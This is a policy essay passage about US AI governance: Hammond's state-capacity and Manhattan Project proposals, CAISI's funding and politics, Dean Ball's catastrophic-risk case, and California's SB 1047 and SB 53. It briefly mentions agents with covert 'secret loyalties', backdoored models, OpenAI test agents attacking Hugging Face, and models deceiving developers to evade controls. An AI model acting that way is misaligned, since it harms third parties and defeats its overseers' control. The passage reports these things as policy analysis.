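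Mowshowitz wanted the government to be able to intervene as well as watch. If a lab reports that its model failed a test, the report does little good unless somebody can act on it. Hammond would give officials a lot of discretion, because events move fast and he thinks it unwise to write a comprehensive law while the technology is still changing. Mowshowitz accepted this as a general principle, but warned that a slow government can't safely wait long.

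### Reforming the machinery of government

Hammond wrote that AI would also disrupt government offices, which would need "firmware-level" reforms to keep up. Firmware is the basic software that a device's other programs depend on, and he used the word to mean the civil service, procurement, administrative procedure and the structure of agencies. An office that tests AI models has to hire specialists, rent computers and sometimes issue rules. Before it issues a binding rule, it usually has to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them, and the labs may release several new models in the meantime.

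In *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview with Dean Ball in the newsletter Statecraft, the interviewer cited press reports from May 2025 that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was personally approving every contract worth more than $100,000. The department's weather and ocean agency had over 200 contracts waiting for him, and 5,700 more were due to expire that year. Some were for office supplies. Ball replied that a clear chain of command can fail in this way, in a company as much as in a government, when the person at the top won't delegate. Lutnick's department also houses the federal office that tests AI models.

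Hammond and Mowshowitz disagreed about how much reform to expect from politicians. Hammond thought Congress would need to legislate at a pace not seen since Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. Mowshowitz thought Congress could not do that, and hoped it would get a few big things right and let the rest of the government react without it.

Hammond and Mowshowitz also disagreed about how cautious agencies should be in using AI themselves. Hammond argued that extra layers of review, such as those Biden's budget office had ordered, made a systemic failure of government more likely. Mowshowitz thought such a failure was inevitable without any such rules. Hammond now gives more attention to the risks of careless adoption. When he announced FAI's Super Intelligence team on 2 November 2026, he warned that agencies could compromise their systems by admitting untested AI agents with "secret loyalties,"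 which covertly serve someone other than their user. His two positions are compatible if the review consists of technical tests rather than paperwork, but agencies need capable staff to run those tests.

The renamed team aims to prepare policymakers for much more capable AI. Its recent work covers matters that Hammond thinks policymakers do not yet understand. For example, lawmakers lack a good definition of a humanoid robot, so a careless law might also cover robot vacuum cleaners. Other work deals with cyberattacks, threats to the encryption that protects online communication, and manufacturing in space. The Trump administration uses the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, and Hammond has asked the government to reserve it for frontier systems.

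### A Manhattan Project for AI safety

Hammond had made a much larger proposal in May 2023, when he called for a government project modelled on the one that built the atomic bomb in a Politico essay, *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He gave the details a week later in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The government would compel the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture, where they would disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules. Officials would sort AI work into three tiers, like the safety levels of biology laboratories.

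| Tier | Work in the tier | What companies would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Low-risk work with existing models, including almost all commercial products | Nothing new |
| Orange | Medium-risk research, such as models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time | Disclose plans in confidence, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the model's weights private |
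| Red | High-risk research, including the largest training runs | Do the work in secure government data centres under official oversight |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The Red data centres would have an "air gap," meaning no connection to outside networks, so that a dangerous model could not escape onto the internet. This part of the proposal looks more sensible now that OpenAI's test agents have attacked Hugging Face than it may have in 2023.

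Hammond wanted the government to discover dangerous AI abilities years before they reached the market, without slowing AI down. It would do this by training models that were too expensive for companies to build yet. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million and that of the original Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money. With several billion dollars, he thought, the government could study such models well before the industry built them. It could also deliberately train models to misbehave, which he considered too risky for a private company.

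The project would also pay for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI had recently used GPT-4 to write explanations for the 307,200 artificial neurons in GPT-2, a much older model. Only about 1,000 of the explanations, or 0.3 percent, accounted for at least 80 percent of a neuron's behaviour. Hammond saw a market failure here. Few outside researchers could get full access to large models, and companies had little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models that were easier to understand but worked less well. Government data centres would give academics models to study. The government would also use other machines to train models for its agencies, to keep sensitive data out of private hands and hedge against corporate power.

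The project might build the uncontrollable superintelligence it was meant to guard against. Hammond admitted this but preferred to find out under controlled conditions. If making AI safe is as hard as the pessimists think, he argued, then "we're either dead anyway" or the project would produce solid evidence for shutting the work down. He leaves out a third possibility, that the problem is hard but could be solved with more time. In that case, rushing to build the most powerful model could cause a disaster that slower work would have avoided.

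The plan is also in tension with Hammond's opposition to licensing. He objected to a European proposal to ban unlicensed language models, arguing that it would stifle open-source research while criminals kept using models already in circulation. Yet the Red tier would stop a company from training its largest models in its own buildings, a heavier restriction than requiring approval. He defends the tier by arguing that it would affect only a few projects, while the European rule would have affected thousands of developers. The theses of the following year proposed much lighter requirements for the labs, mainly testing and disclosure.

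### Abundance and effective government

The abundance movement also wants a capable state, but for different reasons. In *Abundance*, Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that voters should judge a government by what it delivers, and that American liberals have paid too much attention to procedure. One of their models is Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme in which the federal government paid companies in advance for Covid vaccines and removed obstacles to making and distributing them. The programme reduced a danger by speeding up a protective technology. Under the same approach to AI, the government would pay for defences and security research before a crisis.

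The Institute for Progress, a think tank close to the movement, has applied this idea to data centres. Ball recounts in the Statecraft interview that Tim Fist, the institute's director of emerging technology policy, wanted the government to let companies build data centres on federal land if they accepted conditions such as guarantees of cybersecurity. The main danger is theft, because a spy or criminal who copied a model's weights could run it elsewhere and remove its safeguards. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, noted in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the labs were not yet equipped to protect their weights from China.

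Under such a deal, a company that wanted a site would sign a lease, strengthen its defences and then train whatever it liked. The government would not need to judge the model or delay its release. The model would be less likely to be stolen, and the company would get a site in return. The deal would not stop a developer from releasing its own model carelessly.

Ball considered the security concern real and preferred this version to most plans for federal land, but he distrusted the political incentives. He said that a lease is only text, and that once the government is a company's landlord, it can demand whatever it wants. He also doubted that a lack of land was holding data centres back, and the institute's own staff accept that there is private land all over the country. A company will therefore agree to expensive security only if the government offers something it can't easily buy elsewhere,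 and a later government might use the same bargaining power for purposes unrelated to safety.

### CAISI

The existing office closest to Hammond's idea of a monitor is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It belongs to the Commerce Department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025, then renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

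CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified evaluations and focuses on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also tests foreign models for hidden backdoors. It cannot require a lab to hand over a model or postpone a release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that nobody in the government or at the labs has to act on CAISI's findings.

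The staff is small but widely respected. Its head of AI safety in mid-2026 was Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI. Hammond had endorsed Christiano's idea of deliberately training badly behaved models in 2023. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six teams, including one for cyber, one for chemistry and biology, and one that assesses frontier models before release. None of the teams was hiring at the end of September 2026.

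Congress gives CAISI about $10 million a year. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year government loan. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of Hammond's upper estimate for training GPT-4, so CAISI can test other people's frontier models but could not afford to build its own. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the funding gap at about eight to one. The two estimates are close after accounting for the loan, and both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

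Funding is the least disputed part of the problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources," as FedScoop (2026) reported. A budget presentation by NIST (2026) includes a request to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would give CAISI a basis in law. Transformer reports that the bill's supporters wanted to give CAISI more money, but a procedural rule limited them to $20 million, which is less than the administration requested.

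### What the AI Action Plan asked for

The White House's *AI Action Plan* (July 2025) gave CAISI much of its present work. Ball told Statecraft that the plan was a "should" document with no "shalls," and he designed its more than 90 recommendations so that agencies could carry them out with the powers and budgets they already had. CAISI therefore received seventeen tasks but no new authority to compel companies.

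Several of the plan's recommendations closely match Hammond's idea of a government that can see what is happening. The plan recommended that CAISI work with frontier labs to test their models for national security risks, that federal agencies give priority to recruiting leading AI researchers, and that intelligence agencies collect information on foreign frontier projects. It also recommended that the Defense Department's research agency lead a research programme on interpretability and ways to control AI systems, because developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer.

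Other recommendations are for emergency preparation. The federal cybersecurity agency would add AI to its instructions for responding to attacks, and security officers across the government would consult CAISI when appropriate. A new centre would share warnings about AI threats with the operators of critical infrastructure. Charlie Bullock liked this part because preparation makes the country more resilient without directly burdening innovation, though he said the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

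The biosecurity provisions show how a government can reduce a risk from AI without making rules about AI. Some companies make DNA to order, and a terrorist could use it to build a dangerous virus. Under the plan, every institution with federal research money would have to buy only from suppliers that check both the requested sequence and the customer, and this would be enforced rather than left to a signed promise. The plan also recommends that suppliers share data on suspect customers, which could help them catch a buyer who splits an order between several suppliers to avoid suspicion. An AI model might still explain how to make the virus, but the buyer would find it harder to get the material. The requirement has a large gap, because buyers without federal money could still use suppliers that don't run these checks.

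### What became of the capacity

Ball said that writing the plan was difficult but that "the hard part is the implementation." He said the White House science office where he worked had 25 or 30 people when he left, compared with about 150 under Biden, and argued that the smaller office had achieved more. His interviewer replied that someone still has to check every week that a reluctant agency is doing what it agreed to do, and that a cabinet secretary has no time for this. Ball conceded that the office would need more staff. He also said that deadlines help, and that things get done if the White House continues to care about them.

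The White House's treatment of CAISI in 2026 fell well short of this. In April it removed the office's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Axios reported in *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). In November the office still had no permanent head, and the director of NIST was filling in. Hiring at CAISI also halted, although an earlier plan had given priority to recruiting leading researchers such as Burns.

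In June 2026, the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. Senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials about the reported order in a letter of 26 June. CAISI's website does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the order either came after that date or did not cover every assessment. Transformer also found that OpenAI and Anthropic had credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities in their recent models, and CAISI with none.

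Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politicians will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could be right, because a center that depends on the president's interest gains from his attention but suffers when his priorities change.

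The office kept its technical skill through these changes, but it had no legal protection against them. Its experience supports the public choice economists' warning that officials will not necessarily use state capacity as its advocates hope. It does not prove that a well-funded monitor would fail, since the United States has not built one.

### Could the same capacity serve surveillance?

A government that can hire AI experts, collect information from companies and run its own models can use these powers against its citizens. Hammond's Manhattan Project would have given agencies a platform for training models on sensitive government data. He presented this as a way to protect privacy, but officials who connected tax, health and police records to a powerful model would also know a great deal about everyone. The Action Plan poses a smaller risk. It asks CAISI to test Chinese models for Communist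 Party talking points, and the same methods can measure whether an American model agrees with the president. It also tells agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias."

Hammond doesn't deny that a capable state can do evil. Part of his reply is that rules for frontier labs require information about only a handful of companies, while rules for particular uses of AI, which sound friendlier to markets, often reach much further. Mowshowitz argued that to regulate uses, officials have to check what everyone is doing with the technology, which he thought would naturally lead to universal surveillance. Hammond also argues that a weak state is no protection, since a government caught without defences may turn to surveillance anyway.

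This is a good defence of CAISI, whose tests examine models and need little or no information about the public. It is less convincing as a defence of the rest of the programme. Firmware-level reform would help every agency adopt AI faster, including the police and immigration authorities. Some procedures that slow an agency down, such as the duty to publish a draft rule and answer objections, also give citizens a chance to stop it. In 2020 Hammond asked for two safeguards, protective technology and a state that answers to its citizens, and faster hiring and purchasing provide neither. Published evaluations would at least let outsiders see what the government was testing for, but the administration has stopped CAISI from releasing them.

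## Why does Dean Ball want rules for catastrophic risk and almost nothing else?

Ball thinks that markets, courts and existing laws can deal with most of the harm AI does, but not with a disaster that would cost more than any AI company could pay. He also expects the US government to take control of the most powerful AI unless the law first gives the government a limited role. He set out both arguments in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay published in Hyperdimensional on 5 May 2026, the month before he announced his move to OpenAI. Ball and Hammond both use "Leviathan" to mean the state and fear that officials will turn AI against citizens, but Ball focuses on limiting government and Hammond on making it more capable.

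### What Ball opposes

Ball describes himself as a classical liberal on most policy questions, with a conservative's attachment to the world as it is. He considers the state a "tragic necessity" and writes that he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation." He doesn't want new laws on algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats some groups worse than others, or on algorithmic pricing, in which software sets prices. He especially dislikes rules on how engineers design algorithms, whether set by legislatures or by juries in lawsuits. He objects to officials building ethics or rules against misinformation into technology, and he rejects most regulation of how businesses and consumers use AI. He also opposes pauses and bans on AI development. He opposes taxes or regulations to protect jobs from AI because he doesn't see that problem yet.

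Ball doesn't think existing law is good either, and would repeal whole areas of it so that robots, drones and self-driving cars can spread. He told Robert Wiblin in the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in September 2025, that machines could inspect building sites much more cheaply if workplace safety rules did not require a person to do it.

He also expects people whose jobs AI threatens to use the law to protect themselves. He called Nevada's and Illinois's bans on chatbots providing mental health services "ugly interest group politics." He fears that a central AI regulator would attract the same pressure. If Congress set up an office to prevent AI-assisted pandemics, teachers' unions might get it to keep AI out of classrooms. He therefore wants any exception to his general opposition to be narrow and hard for other groups to take over.

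### Four reasons for an exception

Ball makes an exception for catastrophic risks, which he defines narrowly to include human misuse of AI but not AI that acts against people on its own. He writes that some AI systems might already help attackers cripple hospitals, banks and power plants, and that biological weapons will probably become a problem soon.

Ball's simplest reason for wanting rules is that mass death and destruction are very bad. He adds that national defence is one of the main reasons to have a state, so even someone who wants a very small state should expect it to deal with attacks on this scale. His economic reason is that companies have too little incentive to prevent a disaster that would cost far more than they are worth. His most important reason may be that he thinks the security agencies will certainly get involved once AI models can serve as weapons.

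The appeal to national defence does not show that the state should make rules for AI companies, because the state could protect the likely targets instead. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to Derek Thompson, who co-wrote *Abundance*. They accept that people will misuse AI, but they would rather pay experts to find security flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic DNA, than restrict what AI companies may release. These defences work whichever model an attacker uses, which matters because, they say, models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones.

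Dean Ball told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, that most of what governments should do about catastrophic risk is defensive work rather than regulation. He wants AI companies to disclose what they find, partly so that everyone else knows what to defend against. For example, if a lab's tests show that its new model can find flaws in the software that controls power stations, the operators need to know before attackers have a similar model.

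### Why the threat of lawsuits is too weak

Ball normally trusts lawsuits to make companies careful. A carmaker that expects to pay damages for deaths caused by faulty brakes has good reason to test them. This works because the carmaker can afford to pay.

In Ball's example, an attacker uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. He values Anthropic at $800 billion. If a court ordered the company to pay for all of it, the company would go bankrupt and the victims would recover at most 16 percent of their losses. The rest of the cost would fall on other people, which economists call a negative externality.

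To see how this affects the company's decisions, suppose there is a 1 percent chance of the attack and that a precaution costing $20 billion would prevent it entirely. Neither the probability nor the price comes from Ball. The expected losses are:

society's expected loss = chance of attack × damage

company's expected loss = chance of attack × damage or the company's value, whichever is smaller

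Society's expected loss is 1 percent of $5 trillion, or $50 billion, so the precaution is well worth its $20 billion cost. But the company can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is at most 1 percent of $800 billion, or $8 billion. If it cares only about money, it won't take the precaution.

The result depends on the chance of an attack:

| Chance of the attack | Society's expected loss | Company's greatest expected loss | Is the $20 billion precaution worth buying? |
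|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5 billion | $0.8 billion | No |
| 1% | $50 billion | $8 billion | For society, but not for the company |
| 3% | $150 billion | $24 billion | For both |

The precaution is worth its cost to society if the chance of an attack is above 0.4 percent, but it is worth its cost to the company only if the chance is above 2.5 percent. Between those two figures, the threat of a lawsuit is not enough to make the company buy the precaution, even though society would benefit. Below 0.4 percent, a rule requiring the precaution would waste money.

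Nobody knows the real probability of an AI catastrophe. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that the federal government estimate the costs by requiring insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years with hypothetical terrorist attacks. These prices would still be guesses, but people would have to state their assumptions.

A company has even less incentive to adopt measures that would make a disaster smaller without preventing it. Suppose a faster way of shutting down a misused model would cut the damage from $5 trillion to $1 trillion. At a 1 percent chance of attack, this would save society $40 billion on average but save the company nothing, because $1 trillion is still enough to bankrupt it. Ball told Wiblin that owners mainly take care to avoid the accidents their company could survive, and gave oil spills as an example of damage that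 can far exceed what a company could pay.

Ball overstates his case when he writes that companies have "little incentive" to avoid a catastrophe if doing so costs them money now. A possible loss of $8 billion still justifies substantial safety work, and managers may want to avoid contributing to deaths even if their company wouldn't have to pay for them. Ball told Mounk that the monitoring and protection against tampering that guard against ordinary misuse can also stop a terrorist. He also told Wiblin that the research on whether liability makes companies more careful is "pretty conflicted." The calculation does show that companies will probably spend too little on preventing a catastrophe, which is enough for his argument.

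Mounk suggested that lawsuits might also fail because, if there were 300 AI companies, each might ignore its own small chance of causing a disaster even though the combined risk was large. If each had a 0.1 percent chance, independently of the others, the chance that at least one caused a disaster would be 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26 percent. But a small probability does not by itself make lawsuits fail. They fail when the company cannot pay or its managers ignore unlikely events. A company that could pay $5 trillion in damages would count a 0.1 percent chance of doing so as a $5 billion cost.

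Larger companies would have better incentives, since one worth $5 trillion could pay for all the damage in Ball's example. But Ball worries about the power of very large companies, and told Wiblin that an OpenAI worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem."

Ball also doesn't want courts to make AI companies pay for every harm. He said lawsuits over side effects helped destroy American vaccine manufacturing in the 1970s, even though, in his view, vaccines did more good than harm. Manufacturers had to pay for the injuries but received only part of the value of preventing disease. AI companies could face the same problem if they had to pay for all the harm their models did while their customers kept most of the benefit.

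### Limiting the state before it acts

Ball's remaining reason is his fear that once the security agencies understand what frontier AI can do, they will try to keep it for themselves and the people they approve of. He calls this "the ultimate dystopia to avoid," because it would give the state a new instrument of tyranny and deprive everyone else of the scientific and economic benefits. He saw a warning in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military's use of the company's models.

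Ball told Mounk that AI could defeat the legal limits on surveillance. The US government generally needs a warrant to tap someone's phone, but it can buy data about people's movements from private companies and analyse it. Paying an analyst to follow an ordinary family this way has rarely been worthwhile. Millions of AI agents would cut the cost almost to zero, and the government could watch everyone without any change in the law.

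Many libertarians share this fear and respond by denying that AI poses catastrophic risks. Ball thinks denial will gain them a little time at best, because the risks are becoming harder to deny. He tells sceptics of state power to "own the issue" by themselves proposing a limited role for the state. Otherwise, those who want the most control may write the rules after an attack.

Ball quotes Cowen's *A simple model of AI governance*, a Marginal Revolution post from March 2026. Cowen trusts private companies with powerful AI more than he trusts the government, whichever party is in power. But he predicts that if the federal government feels it has no say, "it will lunge and take over the whole thing." He therefore wants "perpetual interference" that can last, that does some good for safety, and that gives governments "some control, and the feeling of control, but not too much control." Ball's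 version would put private institutions between the state and the labs.

### Two dangers, two arguments

Ball's case combines an argument about the danger of AI with one about the danger of government, and either could be right without the other. If no model could help anyone commit a massive attack, companies would not face damages they couldn't pay, but officials might still seize the technology because they believed it was dangerous or wanted it as a weapon. Even if officials had no wish to control AI, a company worth $800 billion still could not pay for $5 trillion of damage.

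The two arguments can also favour different rules. Suppose a law required each lab to brief officials every month. If the briefings revealed dangers that were then fixed, they would make people safer. If they only reassured the officials, they might prevent a government takeover without reducing the danger from AI. A law that let officials approve or reject every new model might prevent more attacks, but it would give the state much of the power Ball wants to keep from it.

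The argument about government works only if a limited role will satisfy officials instead of helping them get a larger one. The historical evidence is mixed. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the federal government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, which suggests that the state can retreat without gaining a permanent role. But Kapoor and Narayanan also write that terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped expand the FBI's surveillance. Ball's strategy makes more sense if a large AI attack is likely, because frightened voters will probably accept more state control.

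Ball's strategic argument may also justify more than he wants. A Hyperdimensional reader commented on the essay that job losses could lead the left to overreact, just as a security threat could lead the right to. By Ball's reasoning, people who dislike heavy regulation should prepare a modest response to job losses now. Ball says he is much less certain about jobs and doesn't think it prudent to design a solution to a problem that may not exist. That uncertainty is a stronger reason not to pass a law than not to draft one.

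### Why Ball would otherwise wait

Ball generally favors restraint because he thinks an early law can lock society into a bad arrangement. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, a Hyperdimensional essay from September 2025, he argues that every policy contains guesses about the future "made by specific people at a specific time and place." The law stays in place even when those guesses turn out to be wrong, as they often do. He would invest his own money based on his forecasts, but he wants much more confidence before recommending a policy that could affect millions of people. He told Wiblin that being 60 or 70 percent sure of a picture of the future was not enough.

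His best example is the European Union's AI Act. He told Mounk that officials wrote most of it before ChatGPT appeared, when a typical AI system did one job, such as predicting whether a bank's customer would repay a loan. Officials therefore focused the law on "consequential decisions" like approving the loan. Its assumptions were out of date in about three years. An insurer might now use one language model for 10,000 different tasks, including research, writing and software, and it is hard to say which of them form part of a decision.

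Ball expects this to happen again. Today's models do not learn new skills from experience as people do, and he described to Wiblin two ways developers might change that. They might give a model a much larger working memory, and existing rules could then need little change. Or they might let a model rewrite its own weights as it works, so the model a company tested in January would be different by March. A law written for one approach could be useless or harmful if developers took the other.

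He also worries that early regulation could harm open-source AI, which anyone can download and change. He entered the field partly to defend it, because widely available models may prevent a few companies from gaining too much power. But he told Wiblin that he might be wrong and that open-source AI might turn out to be "terrible." He sees this uncertainty as a reason to avoid large, permanent decisions.

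Another of Ball's arguments for restraint is that a whole society can discover and respond to change better than a few officials can. He takes it from the twentieth-century economist Friedrich Hayek and philosopher Michael Oakeshott, who both thought society had no single destination. In Ball's account, many people make ambitious attempts to change the world and most fail, but the few who succeed create much of society's value. A company can plan everything from the top because customers and workers can go elsewhere if the plan is bad. Everyone has to live with a government's bad plan, so Ball wants the government to hold back and let others experiment.

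A case involving children's safety supports Ball's claim that experts often fail to foresee which harms will matter. In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had killed himself found that he had discussed suicide with ChatGPT at length. Ball noted that his own AI Action Plan had not dealt with children's safety, and neither had the AI Act or President Biden's order on AI. After the case, OpenAI announced parental controls and a system to estimate users' ages, although no new law required them. Ball credited the threat of lawsuits, and contrasted OpenAI with social media companies, which US law largely protects from liability for what their users post. The case also shows a drawback of relying on lawsuits, which come only after someone has been hurt.

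This is why Ball makes an exception for catastrophes. Society can learn from thousands of small mistakes, but it may not get a second chance after an engineered pandemic. He also accepts early action when a threat is well understood. For example, governments are already replacing encryption that quantum computers could break, because mathematicians understand the danger and have a good idea of how to meet it.

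Ball's warning about lock-in applies to rules for catastrophic risk too. He told Mounk that lawmakers should reduce the problem by basing laws on what will stay the same. People will still want to avoid AI-engineered pandemics in ten years, even if the best way to prevent them has changed. A law can therefore name the danger and require companies to explain how they measure and reduce it, without specifying the method. If a disaster leads to a lawsuit, the court can compare what the company did with what its competitors did.

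Wiblin objected that waiting for certainty could mean acting too late, and that early rules would let governments learn and improve. A reader of Hyperdimensional added that waiting also puts society on a path that may be hard to leave. Ball himself predicts that AI politics will become cruder and more hostile, so a sensible law that could pass today may be impossible to pass in three years. This is a serious problem for him, because he uses similar reasoning when he tells sceptics of the state to act before the security agencies do. He is willing to change his mind quickly, and supported a California safety bill in 2025 after opposing an earlier one, but legislatures take longer to change course.

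### Is leaving AI alone also a way to remake the world?

Ball writes that AI may one day do enough of the state's work to make new kinds of civilisation possible. This intrigues him as a classical liberal, but as a conservative he distrusts "top-down projects to remake the world." Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* argues that these two views conflict, because letting companies build superintelligence is such a project. Classical liberals want the government to leave business alone so that nobody gains total power, but some people in the AI industry think they are building something that could rule the world.

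The argument relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "singleton," a world order with one decision-maker at the top. If one AI project got far enough ahead of its rivals, it might be able to set one up. A government that did not intervene would then have let a private company do what classical liberals most fear from the state.

Ball replied that he doesn't consider a singleton likely. In his answers to Hyperdimensional readers, he had argued that markets work against one. A chipmaker that uses AI agents will insist that the developer keep the chipmaker's secrets from its rivals, so no single system will know everything. He told Compact that the Industrial Revolution was a better comparison. It remade the world in ways nobody could have predicted, and much of it "was done to people rather than by them," but it eventually made life better. He added that a reasonable person could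 have opposed it at the time, and that he might have done so himself.

This reply answers the charge that the change must be top-down. Thousands of competing factory owners remade Britain without a common plan, and many AI companies could do the same. The magazine would be right if one company won, and its complaint has some force even if none does. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, Ball predicts that companies run almost entirely by AI would outcompete those with more human staff wherever the law allowed it. Few people could avoid that economy, though nobody would have designed it or voted for it.

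The Industrial Revolution is also a weak guide to how AI will turn out. Ball told Wiblin that its first decades were "quite brutal," and that the earlier shift to farming probably left people worse nourished for a very long time, though historians disagree. Britain also passed laws on factory safety and child labour as it industrialised, so the good result does not show that governments should do almost nothing. Ball accepts that the tension remains.

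### Is "perpetual interference" too vague?

Another Hyperdimensional reader complained that Cowen's phrase is "too vague to be meaningful," and it is too vague to guide policy. Cowen says the government should have some control but not too much, without saying how much is too much. Someone could use his model to defend a duty to publish test results, a private audit or an official review of each model before release. When Ball's essay appeared, people expected the White House to order some kind of review before release. One reader hoped it would be a light check that did not become full control, but Cowen's model offers lawmakers no guidance on how to prevent that.

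Kapoor and Narayanan offer a more exact test of how extreme an intervention is. They consider it more extreme if it restricts people because of a harm that has not yet happened, burdens companies that did not directly cause the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A disclosure rule passed by a legislature would burden companies lightly and follow the normal process. An emergency order letting officials block new models would be extreme in all three ways. Kapoor and Narayanan also ask advocates of strong measures to say in advance where they would stop, for example whether they would restrict open models or require approval for each release.

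The reader who called the phrase vague also argued that Ball's modest rules would help the big AI companies by making it harder to publish cheap open models that compete with theirs. Ball denies that he is secretly trying to help the industry capture its regulators. Whether the rules would hinder open models depends on what they require. A developer that only has to publish a safety framework can still release its weights to anyone, but a requirement to get approval could block the release, since nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

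## Which AI safety laws do they accept, and which do they reject?

Ball opposed California's SB 1047 but supported SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He signed SB 53 a year later.

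Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 required a licence. But under SB 1047, a developer could have broken the law by releasing a model that a court later judged too dangerous. SB 53 lets a developer release any model as long as it publishes honest documents, follows its own safety framework and reports incidents.

### How the two California bills differ

The table compares the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with the enacted law, which appears in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

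| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million of computing to train, and of some large modified versions | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| What they must publish | A safety protocol and a yearly auditor's report, with redactions | A safety framework, and a report on each new model that summarises its risk assessments |
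| When they must report incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Which whistleblowers have protection | Employees, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Largest penalties | 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30 percent, for violations that cause harm or imminent danger, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

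SB 1047 had several other requirements that SB 53 lacks. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down promptly and completely. It could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which broadly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. A senior officer would have signed a yearly statement of compliance, and from 2026 an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model.

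An earlier version of SB 53 also required audits starting in 2030. Legislators removed that requirement before the final votes, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show.

SB 1047 would have allowed much larger penalties than SB 53 does. For a model whose computing cost $1 billion, the first penalty under SB 1047 could have been up to $100 million, and later ones up to $300 million. California's maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company that has to pay it. SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but it sets no such penalty for them.

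The two bills also define an incident differently. SB 1047 would have covered any event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm because a model acted on its own or because technical controls failed. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack within 72 hours. Under SB 53, the clearest ground for reporting it would be a clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That clause applies only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such deception.

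SB 53 is in one respect broader than Ball's own definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only human misuse. The law also covers models that evade the control of their developer or user, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

### Why Ball changed his mind

Ball began writing about SB 1047 in February 2024, about a day after Wiener released the text. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, the bill still required developers in May to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not contribute to large-scale harm. By August, legislators had replaced this with a duty of reasonable care, under which a court would consider how carefully a developer had acted rather than expect it to vouch for the result.

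Ball told 80,000 Hours that the last amendments were "quite productive" and that there was a plausible case for the final bill. He remained moderately opposed because he was less sure than its supporters about the exact nature of the risks. He also thought the liability provisions were premature and disliked the use of training compute to decide which models to cover.

Many AI safety advocates thought the final bill required very little. The AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed a letter, quoted in *AI policy should prioritize visibility into trajectories*, that called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology." Newsom's view was closer to Ball's. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, he used his veto message to reject any solution not based on an empirical study of where AI was heading. He then appointed a working group, whose June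 2025 report became the basis for SB 53.

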